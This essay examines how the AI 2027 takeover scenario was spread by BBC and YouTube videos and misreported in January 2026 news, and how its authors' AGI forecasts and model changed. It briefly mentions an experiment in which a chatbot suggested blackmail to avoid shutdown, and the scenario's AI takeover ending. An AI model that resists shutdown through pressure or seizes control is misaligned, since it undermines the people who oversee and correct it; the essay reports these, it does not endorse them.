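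The narrator also passes on two objections from unnamed critics. The first is that the paper doesn't explain how its AIs make such huge leaps in intelligence. This isn't quite right, because AI 2027 has a published supplement on that question, though critics may well find it unconvincing. The second is that people predicted ten years ago that driverless cars would fill the streets, and the cars still operate in only some cities. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates for AI products, but it applies better to the scenario's robot factories than to its central claim, which is about software doing research inside a company, where nothing has to work safely on a public road.

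Near the end of the video, Larsen describes the slowdown ending, in which the company goes back to a model it trusts more. Even then, he says, a tiny group of people holds so much power that it's "a really, really scary situation". His description fits that ending more accurately than "utopia" does, and the BBC deserves credit for including it in an eight-minute video.

The retelling includes the decision that separates the two endings, but it's easy to miss. OpenBrain's safety team wants to bring back Agent-3, and "others successfully argue it's too risky" with China catching up. The retelling leaves out the committee and its 6–4 vote. Viewers can first tell that this was the turning point when Larsen explains what happens if the company does go back, and they may not realize it even then.

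The BBC raises doubts sooner than Floyd does. In the first few sentences, the narrator calls the paper "controversial and influential" and says viewers will hear from a prominent critic. But Marcus doesn't appear until 5:39, about 70% of the way through, and Larsen's part begins at 6:53. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, commented under Abramovitch and Austin's post that people watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his. If the BBC's viewers did the same, the average view ended at about 3:15, while the video was describing the arrival of superintelligence.

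The Pidgin article includes some things that the video leaves out, such as comments from Yundan Gong, an economist at King's College London who specializes in Chinese technology. She says that Chinese discussion of AI 2027 was mostly on informal forums and personal blogs, where people saw it as semi-science fiction, and that it hadn't received the attention from policymakers that it had in the United States. AI Frontiers later estimated that the Chinese coverage had reached more than a million readers. Both could be right, since people can read about a scenario without starting a policy debate.

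The article also compares the scenario with that week's news. Donald Trump had just published an AI plan calling for American dominance, while China's premier, Li Qiang, was in Shanghai proposing global cooperation. The BBC likens Trump's language to that of the politicians in AI 2027 who put winning the race above the risk of losing control. The comparison is fair, but it's weak support for the scenario's dates, because two governments could compete over AI for decades without anyone building a superintelligence.

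### The Species video

Drew Spartz runs the YouTube channel Species | Documenting AGI. His video *AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover* had 2.86 million views on 27 August 2025, about two months after its release. It therefore came out before the 80,000 Hours film, and it may be the video that already had millions of views when titotal published the critique of the timelines model on 19 June. It was by far the channel's most-viewed video, with just over half of the roughly 5.5 million total views for twelve of Spartz's videos.

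The title is one of the more careful ones on the channel. It uses the word "realistic", and Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted to write a scenario they believed was realistic. "Scenario" is also accurate, and "a" leaves room for others. Spartz had given an earlier video the title "2027: The Year AI Becomes Smarter Than Us", which states the prediction as fact, and another was called "Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029".

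Judged by the five questions, though, the title is still misleading. It puts "AI 2027" next to "AI Takeover", while the scenario's "Takeover" chapter is dated 2030. It mentions only the race ending, and it leaves out how likely a takeover is, whose forecast this is and whether they still hold it. A title is too short to include all of that, but a sentence can include much of it. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, introduced AI 2027 as an account of how we "might" get to AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Her wording separates the two dates and presents the events as possibilities.

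The title matters because people typically watch less than half of a long video. Spartz told Abramovitch and Austin that people watched 30–35% of a video on his channel on average, and gave them his data. They had first assumed that about half of the channel's views were complete. At 30–35%, people would watch 11 to 13 minutes of this nearly 38-minute video, or less given its length. If the story runs in order, a typical viewer stops well before either ending.

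Some people also treated the video as a substitute for the original. The notice for *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?*, a discussion event advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, told people to read the full report "or watch one of these video summaries". It listed the Species video, the 80,000 Hours film and "AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future", a 15-minute adaptation by the channel Looking Glass Universe. AI Futures Project's *Our first project AI 2027* had already warned that "Summaries don't really do it justice", because the point was to work through events step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia.

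Spartz works under different pressures from the BBC or 80,000 Hours. He had spent about $100,000 on all his videos by September 2025, or $200,000 counting a year of his own time, which isn't much more than 80,000 Hours spent on its one film. His channel also earns money from its audience, so he has a direct reason to choose titles that people click on. By his account, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), he made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video got 10 million views.

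That was a different video, and it isn't evidence that he distorted AI 2027, but it does show how much a title alone can change the size of an audience. A title can also be worded with more certainty than the script. Species | Documenting AGI titled a later video *Yes, AI Will Take Your Job. But What Happens NEXT Is Worse*, but the narrator promises to explain how AI "could take your job" and describes the video as a scenario. People who see the title and don't click miss those qualifications.

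### How staging can make a possible event feel certain

The BBC video opens with "This is what the world will look like in about a decade from now." The narrator attributes this to a group of researchers only after a second sentence, about a utopia where people barely work. The attribution keeps the passage from being false, but for a few seconds viewers hear the BBC describe the scenario as fact.

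The narrator says the BBC has illustrated the story with text-to-video AI as an experiment. Captions in the Pidgin article name the tools as Veo, Hailuo and Sora. The scenes include the headquarters of OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, a worried engineer, and a meeting of American and Chinese leaders. Over one scene, the narrator speaks as if reporting from the street: "The anger here is palpable as protesters march against OpenBrain." The march is fictional and set in the future, but the line is what a BBC correspondent would say at a real one.

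A script can keep repeating "in the scenario", but pictures can't show that an event is hypothetical. Footage of a march looks the same whether the march has a 5% or a 95% chance of happening. Second-person narration could also draw attention away from the odds, because a viewer who hears about "your job" will tend to picture losing it before asking how likely that is. This interpretation of the videos could be wrong, because artificial footage might equally remind viewers that the events are made up, especially when the narrator has just said so.

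The people who make these stories believe that form has an effect. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote a scenario partly because one "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The AI 2027 website also presents the story visually, with a panel of statistics that updates as the reader scrolls through the months. Spartz, who has since moved further towards narrative videos, told an audience of creators that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

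There is much less evidence from viewers. In *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok*, one viewer recalled that Spartz's AI 2027 video "made me feel the scenario" through its animated timeline and "visceral music". But this viewer had already heard a long interview with the authors and read the full text, so the video added emotion to an understanding that most of its audience wouldn't have had.

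Kanchwala's article is a better example of a viewer becoming more certain than the video was. The BBC used "might" in its title, which is a question about whether this is how AI could destroy humanity, while Kanchwala promised "chilling footage of exactly how it will happen" in the headline. The staged scenes may have contributed to that certainty. But the BBC had already written that AI "will go rogue" in the video's description, and Kanchwala's first sentence follows that description closely, so the description alone could account for most of the certainty.

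The videos don't seem to have made extinction the public's main worry about AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction lowest among their possible concerns, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the finding in April 2026. It covers the public in general, so people who watched the videos may have come away more worried.

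## How the authors' forecasts lengthened, April 2025 to January 2026

While the videos spread the scenario's dates, its authors moved their own forecasts later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. Neither man had a median of 2027 at the launch, so the change should not be measured from that year. The authors attribute the change in their automated coding forecast more to improvements they made to their model than to new evidence about AI.

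### The record of medians

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of both men's past median forecasts for AGI and gave a reason for most of the changes. AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
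| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the first timelines model; evidence that AI was slowing programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Fast progress in 2025, but no large jumps |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events running slower than the scenario; Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model |

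The authors plot a forecast at the middle of the year when the record gives only a year. On that convention, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland's by three and a half. Lifland's last change, from 2035 to January 2035, made his forecast slightly earlier, though he may just have been stating the same view more precisely.

Before 2025, both medians had mostly been getting earlier. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. It reached 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 by mid-2024, so his January 2026 median was roughly the same as when the team was drafting the scenario.

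The oldest figures are rough. The 2070 figure is a guess based on Kokotajlo's estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and his November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which is not necessarily the same as AGI.

### Corrections to the first model

Lifland began revising the April 2025 timelines model within five weeks of publishing it, mostly on the suggestions of a reader named Peter Johnson. The largest correction, for diminishing returns, added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon model and 8 months to that of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Each further improvement in software takes more work as the easy ideas run out, but the original model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast.

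In an appendix to his and Jurkovic's supplement, dated 7 May 2025, Lifland used his own inputs to give both the most likely and the median years for the arrival of a superhuman coder.

| Model | Version | Median | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | April 2025 | August 2027 | 2026 |
| Time horizon | May 2025 | February 2029 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 |
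| Benchmarks and gaps | May 2025 | March 2030 | 2027 and 2028, about equal |

The medians moved 15 to 18 months later, but 2027 was still the most likely year in one model and roughly tied for most likely in the other. The most likely year barely changed in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which Lifland trusted more.

titotal's critique then exposed the bug that had exaggerated AI's help with research. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) put the combined effect of all the corrections at a little over two years. The time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and its chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. That is a big change for a model published eight months earlier, although 30% is still a high probability for such an event.

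### Evidence about programmers

Lifland's other reason for his July change was "downlift", meaning that AI tools were making people slower. He didn't name a study in the record, but he was probably thinking of a trial METR published that month.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

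This matters to the forecast because the authors expected AI to speed up its own development. If AI isn't yet saving programmers any time, that speed-up is starting from a lower point than they had assumed. The trial also gave reason to doubt AI researchers' own reports that the tools make them faster.

The trial was small, though, and used AI tools from early 2025. Its participants also knew their code unusually well, which left less for an AI to add. In a later study, METR found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. According to the AI Futures Project, METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

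### Kokotajlo's change in August

Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after talking to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He said he broadly agreed with the view Greenblatt set out in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that AI abilities would jump that year, and that by August AIs might be able to do tasks that take skilled humans eight hours, with 50% reliability. That didn't happen, even though companies greatly expanded their training. Progress was still faster than usual, with the length of tasks AIs could do at that reliability doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

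Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast in a year when AI was improving faster than its historical trend. This is reasonable if he had expected even faster progress, as someone with a median forecast of 2028 would have to. A year without a jump in progress mainly lowers the probability of the earliest dates. Greenblatt, for example, cut his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but his estimate for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

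Kokotajlo still expected faster progress than Greenblatt did. They disagreed about how likely the time horizon was to start doubling much faster before AIs could reliably do month-long tasks. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%, and Greenblatt at 10% or 15%.

### How the AI Futures Model works

At the end of December 2025, the team replaced its two timelines models and its separate takeoff model with one simulation. The simulation, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts from today's AI and runs forward to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than the earlier superhuman coder, which also had to be far faster and cheaper than people.

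A single run works like this:

1. The forecaster guesses how long an AI's time horizon must be for it to count as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's central guess was three years of human work, done with 80% reliability.
2. The model converts that time horizon into "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. An AI trained with ten times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.
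3. The model then works out how quickly effective compute will grow. The forecaster supplies projections for computing power and for the number of human researchers. Algorithms improve through research, which needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and gets harder as it advances.
4. As AIs improve, they take over more of the coding. This speeds up research, which speeds up the growth of effective compute. When effective compute reaches the level from step 2, the Automated Coder arrives.
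5. AIs also develop "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. When their taste matches that of the best human researcher, the model has reached a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs people for AI research.
6. From there, AIs improve themselves until they reach TED-AI and then superintelligence. How fast this goes depends largely on whether their research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

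Lifland told AXRP that the model measures progress in effective compute instead of years because effective compute can account for two things that a trend over time leaves out. Companies can't keep increasing their spending and hiring at the current pace, which could make a trend over time too optimistic, and AI is contributing more to research, which could make it too pessimistic.

As in the first model, the forecaster also has to estimate how likely the doublings are to speed up. Lifland raised his estimate from 45% to about 90%. His forecast lengthened even though he had become much more confident in this assumption, the one titotal attacked most.

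The forecast depends heavily on that choice. Kokotajlo found that with a steady doubling rate, and his other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive about five years later, in 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model and found that changing the doubling rate assumption alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

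Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, built a version of the model with only eight inputs and no speeding up of the time horizon. In its median case, AI does more than 99% of AI research by about 2032. This is some evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend entirely on one doubtful guess, but it isn't an independent check, because Kwa started from the same model and took several inputs from other forecasters' educated guesses.

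### Where the three to five years came from

The team announced that the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. They got this range by comparing single runs for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's central estimates. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 if the doublings sped up and September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gave December 2031. They broke down the larger difference, about five years, as follows.

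| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments, as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the five-year lengthening came directly from AIs falling behind the time-horizon trend that Lifland had expected. Most of the rest came from changes in how the authors modelled research. The largest of these changes includes the diminishing returns and the bug that Lifland had dealt with earlier in 2025, so some of the lengthening predated the team's announcement by several months.

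His own forecast had moved much less. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's date, because he distrusted the model. In December 2025 his median for an Automated Coder, a similar but not identical milestone, was mid-2032, so the change was closer to two years than five.

### Three dates from one forecaster

A forecaster who uses a model like this can give three different dates for the same milestone.

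- **A run with every input at its median.** The forecaster sets each input to its middle value and runs the model once. This is easy to display as a single line on a graph.
- **The median of many random runs.** The computer draws a value for every input from the range the forecaster thinks possible, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecaster then takes the median of the resulting dates.
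- **The all-things-considered forecast.** The forecaster looks at the model's results, then adjusts them for whatever the model leaves out or might have wrong. This is what the forecaster actually believes.

A small invented example shows why the first two don't match. Suppose a project starts in January 2026 and has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or five years. The table gives the total years for each combination.

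| | Second stage: 1 year | Second stage: 2 years | Second stage: 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage: 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **First stage: 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **First stage: 5 years** | 6 | 7 | 10 |

If both stages take their median length of two years, the run ends after four years, in January 2030. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 10 years, so the median total is six years and the median finishing date is January 2032. The median total is longer than four years because there is a five-in-nine chance that at least one stage takes five years, even though the chance for each stage is only one in three.

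The median of the combinations can also be shorter than the run with median inputs. If the two stages were alternative routes to the same goal, and the project needed only the faster one, the run with median inputs would take two years, but the median of the nine combinations would be one year.

Lifland's April 2025 forecasts for a superhuman coder show how far apart the three kinds of date can be. The model here is the time-horizon model.

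| Kind of date | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Every input at its median | January 2027 or September 2028, depending on whether doublings speed up |
| Median of many random runs | August 2027 |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 |

The authors themselves didn't always distinguish between these. In the December announcement, they called the three-to-five-year change a shift in "our median", although they had calculated the range from single runs with median inputs.

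There is no fixed rule for turning the model's date into a forecaster's own. Lifland moved the new model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He moved its median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and on the wider economy. His range for the Automated Coder was very wide, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

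Kokotajlo kept the new model's median but widened the range around it. He put about a 9% chance on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on AGI still not existing in 2050. He intuitively expected AI to advance faster than the model's forecast, but thought this intuition was probably wrong. He still expected much the same sequence of events as in AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer.

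He also wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to shorten his forecast within a few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that he did so in April 2026.

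## News reports in January 2026 that the forecast had been delayed

On 6 January 2026, six days after the AI Futures Project published its new model, the Guardian ran a report by Aisha Down under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". An editor of the Wikipedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* cited it the same day. Other newspapers, a business magazine and several trade sites soon ran the story. Most of the articles reported a forecast that AI would automate coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that superintelligence would follow in 2034. They made the change in Kokotajlo's forecast look much bigger than it was. The 2034 date wasn't his, and his median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

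### The Guardian's opening

The Irish Examiner ran the same report under almost the same headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the first sentence, Kokotajlo has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and thinks AI will take longer than he first predicted to code autonomously and so speed up its own development.

The part about coding is accurate. In April 2025 Kokotajlo told Lawfare there was a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by early 2028. Lifland said on AXRP that Kokotajlo's median in the January 2026 forecasts was 2029 for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The Guardian also called AI 2027 a scenario that "envisions" what could follow from unchecked AI development, and it put "possible" in its headline. This wording is more restrained than the Times's "Total A.I. Domination".

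"Timeline for AI doom" is less accurate. Kokotajlo had revised his estimates of when AI would automate coding and reach AGI. The story puts human extinction in mid-2030 in one of its two endings, but the timelines and takeoff supplements of April 2025 didn't forecast whether or when AI might kill anyone, so there was no earlier forecast of doom to delay. The new model doesn't forecast this either.

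### What the other outlets reported

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives much the same new dates as two trade-site articles from 7 January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). Sheridan (2026) wrote the most dramatic version, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, for the business magazine Inc.

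| Outlet | Predicted for 2027 | New date | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | Automated coding (2027 as the most likely year), then superintelligence | Coding in the 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 | The group's model, plus "around 2030" from Kokotajlo |
| Sheridan, in Inc. | Superintelligence and the end of the world, by April | Superintelligence in 2034 | Kokotajlo's |
| eWeek | Fully autonomous coding | Autonomous AI research in the early 2030s, superintelligence nearer 2034 | Kokotajlo and his collaborators |
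| TechCentral.ie | Fully autonomous coding | Coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 | Kokotajlo and his colleagues |

Sheridan's first sentence falsely says that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the story, April 2027 is eight months before superintelligence and more than three years before the extinction. She may have combined the month AI 2027 was published with the year in its title. She then reports that he and his co-authors "are going back on their predictions", though he never made the one she attributes to him.

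The Independent was more careful. It was the only one of these four outlets to call 2027 the "most likely year", and it made clear that humanity dies in "one outcome". But it reported a delay of about three years, even though the dates it gave for superintelligence, late 2027 and 2034, are more than six years apart. The three-year figure could have come from the authors' announcement, where they put full coding automation three to five years later than in their old model, or from Kokotajlo's remark about 2030.

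The expert in the headline who warned that AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds was Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford whom the Independent interviewed. He said this would be a risk if nobody works out how to make AI safe, and that it is an open question how far away we are from that point. He disagreed with the scenario's timeline, but because the headline also included the phrase "doom timeline", a reader could easily assume that the warning and the dates came from the same person.

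eWeek gave its article the subheading "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End", but the text underneath is milder. It notes that Kokotajlo has always presented AI 2027 as one possible future, and it describes the slowdown ending, which many retellings leave out. It also misreports him on an important point. Kokotajlo had written that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. In eWeek's paraphrase, 2027 was "only a central estimate" at the time. A central estimate normally means something like a median, so eWeek's readers learned nearly the opposite of what he had said.

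TechCentral.ie reported that the 2027 date had been a probabilistic estimate, but its subheading said the "doomer scenario" had been pushed back to 2030. That would be no delay, because people die in 2030 in AI 2027. The article's text gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence and makes the same mistake as the BBC, saying the original scenario could end with humanity's extinction by the mid-2030s.

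The Daily Mirror went further than any of these with the headline "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", although no forecast by the AI Futures Project gives an exact time until the end of humanity.

### Signs of copying

The Guardian's report is the earliest with a known date, and at least one of the others probably relied on it. The Guardian describes a scenario in which "unchecked AI development" leads to a superintelligence that destroys humanity "after outfoxing world leaders". TechCentral.ie, which credits its article to the news site Business AM, describes "uncontrolled development" leading to a superintelligent entity that would "overtake world leaders" and destroy humanity. The ideas come in the same order, and "overtake" looks like "outfoxing" after a rewrite or a translation.

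Sheridan, eWeek and TechCentral.ie also all cite Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk management, and mention OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two of them cite Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI. The three writers probably did not pick the same people independently.

Sheridan's article quotes Murray as saying that for a scenario like AI 2027 to happen, AI would need more practical skills "that are useful in real-world complexities". eWeek's article quotes him making the same point, but the wording is "a lot more practical, real-world skills". At least one of the two articles changed the quotation, which suggests that some writers were working from someone else's article. The five outlets that reported a delay to the 2030s therefore did not all read the new model independently.

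These writers also said the forecast was delayed because AI had disappointed. Sheridan and eWeek both mentioned its "jagged" performance, meaning it does well at some tasks and badly at others that seem no harder. According to eWeek, Murray added that institutions and politics slow everything down. The model's dates moved mainly because the AI Futures Project had changed how it modelled AI research, although these doubts may be justified.

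### The three errors

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction, sorting the mistakes into three kinds and listing the outlets that had made each. The list included the Washington Post, but the Project didn't link the paper's article with the others.

First, news reports implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone such as a superhuman coder or AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors replied that they had never been confident of this and had stressed their uncertainty several times in AI 2027.

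Second, the outlets compared dates of different kinds. They compared 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, with the date the new model produces when every input is at its median. The Washington Post also compared 2027 with the new medians that Kokotajlo had given in a post on X.

Reporters also presented the new model's results with Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Visitors to the model's website saw those results first.

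| Outlet | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared different kinds of date | Gave Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | – | Yes, in both ways | Yes |
| The Independent | – | Yes | Yes |
| Inc. | Yes | – | – |

### What had moved, and by how much

The gap between 2027 and 2034 is seven years. Using the authors' own figures, we can account for the gap one change at a time and see how much of it came from a change of mind. Where a date is given only as a year, the table uses the middle of that year.

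| Date | What it is | Change from the row above | Did a forecaster change his mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Most likely year for AGI, April 2025 | – | – |
| 2028 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI, April 2025 | 1 year later | No |
| December 2030 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI, January 2026 | 2½ years later | Yes |
| January 2035 | Lifland's median for AGI, January 2026 | 4 years later | No |
| 2034 | Superintelligence in the new model, with Lifland's settings | ½ year earlier | No |

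Kokotajlo's revision accounts for only two and a half of the seven years. The largest step, four years, comes from his disagreement with Lifland, which existed before either of them revised his forecast. The sizes depend somewhat on the order of the steps. If we switch to Lifland first, the date moves from 2028 to his April 2025 median of 2031 and then to January 2035, so his revision accounts for three and a half years. Either way, at least half of the apparent delay comes from switching between people, milestones and kinds of date.

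The last row shows another problem with the 2034 date for superintelligence. Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, and superintelligence is by definition a step beyond AGI, so his median for superintelligence couldn't have been 2034. He told AXRP that it was probably 2036. The date in the newspapers came from a single run using Lifland's settings, with every input at its median, and it wasn't anyone's considered forecast, including Lifland's.

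The forecasts changed even less when measured by the most likely year for AGI. Lifland said on AXRP that his and Kokotajlo's most likely year in those forecasts was around 2028 or 2029, one or two years later than in April 2025. He also recalled that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving on the original schedule, by the end of 2027. Readers of the January reports would have been unlikely to guess that his estimate was still that high.

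The reports were more accurate about coding. They moved the coding milestone from 2027 to the early 2030s, a delay of roughly three to six years, and the authors had announced a delay of three to five. But the authors' figure came from comparing two models. The forecasters' own medians moved less, by about two years for Lifland and between one and two for Kokotajlo. Those figures slightly understate the change, because both men had meanwhile switched from forecasting the superhuman coder to forecasting the Automated Coder, an easier milestone.

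A fair headline in January could have been "Kokotajlo now expects AGI around the end of 2030 instead of 2028." That would still have been news, because two and a half years is a large shift for a forecast in nine months.

### How far the complaint holds up

The authors were right about the substance of all three errors, though some of their individual charges don't fit the articles well.

They didn't accuse Inc. of presenting Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view, though no other outlet did so more plainly. Sheridan writes in Inc., "Now, Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034". They did accuse the Independent, which attributes 2034 to the group's "new modelling" and separately gives Kokotajlo's own prediction as "around 2030". The Independent's subtler fault was to describe his post on X as an explanation of the new model, so readers would naturally take the model's dates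 to be his.

According to the authors' record, he had written the post in November 2025, at least a month before they published the model. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," he wrote, adding that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". The Independent quoted all of this a few lines away from the comparison. Its readers therefore had the one fact that would have corrected the comparison, but no figure for how much longer than 2027 the old timelines had been.

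The post also partly justifies the reporters' accounts. Its first sentence compares events with the scenario, as the newspapers did, so a journalist who wrote that AI was running behind AI 2027 was repeating Kokotajlo, its lead author. His next sentence is more important for understanding how his forecast changed, but it gives the new date, "around 2030", without the median it replaced.

The authors called the comparison in the second error wrong "but tricky" because, they conceded, they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. Their own December announcement had also blurred the distinction between the median and the most likely year. A reporter with a day to write the story would have found 2027 in the title, a new date on the front page of the model's website and an announcement that gave the delay in years. The old medians were in a blog post,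 a supplement and some interviews. The authors first put the old and new figures side by side in the correction, with a graph of both men's medians going back to 2018.

People who knew the scenario well made the same mistake. A few months earlier, 80,000 Hours had stated in its summary of Kokotajlo's interview with Rodriguez that his median for superintelligence was 2027 when he published AI 2027. 80,000 Hours had made the sympathetic film, and its host had just spent hours talking to him. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a footnote to the correction that others besides the journalists had struggled to follow how its views had changed.

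The authors' defence on the first error is weaker for 2025 than for 2026. Anyone who remembered Kokotajlo's "we predict" from Roose's article would have thought he was fairly confident. By January 2026, the foreword had contained the note about later medians for six weeks, so reporters who looked up the scenario had less excuse than the people who had made videos about it the previous summer. The authors' complaint is also less persuasive against the Guardian's opening than against Inc., because the Guardian's "initially predicted" implies a forecast but no particular confidence in it.

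Most of the blame for the third error belongs to the reporters. The website had a note at the top left that the milestones on display used Lifland's settings, and Lifland told AXRP that his name was right next to the graphs. The website showed his version because he was the model's first author. Still, the mix-up was easy to foresee, because Kokotajlo had given most of the interviews and few journalists visiting the site would have been looking for his less famous colleague's forecast.

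### Changes and replies

After the articles came out, the team changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. Lifland said on AXRP that this made sense because Kokotajlo was more prominent. The change fixed the attribution, since visitors were likely to assume the forecast was Kokotajlo's. The team also added a link to the correction near the top of the December announcement, where journalists looking up the model would probably find it.

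One reader of the correction suggested that the authors adopt a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, like the one intelligence analysts use, so that each word always means roughly the same odds. This might have helped with "we predict". It would not have helped with 2034, because the problem there was whose date it was and how the model had produced it.

In the discussion under the correction, another reader asked whether the team had contacted the press. The AI Futures Project answered that it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one publication, which the team didn't name, replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong. The reader advised writing directly to the journalists and their editors, since a general address may not reach them. The Independent's article still gives 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence and has no correction notice.

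## How the authors came back to 2027 during 2026

Soon after newspapers reported the delay, the forecasts began to move earlier again. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to November 2027. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published a post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That headline, which the authors wrote themselves, commits them to the year more firmly than anything in the scenario's foreword.

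### Grading the scenario's first nine months

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. They scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents able to use a computer would arrive but few people would adopt them.

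The 65% is an average of very uneven results. AI 2027 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the forecast of $18 billion. AI's help with software research, which drives the plot, was behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

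METR's time horizon for coding was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April 2025 model run that matched the story's pace. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph that the authors had posted and later apologized for. Anyone who relied on the graph would therefore have thought AI progress was a third slower than in the story, when by this measure it was on pace.

The overall figure also depends on the kind of average. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by subject before averaging, which gave between 58% and 66%. The plain mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

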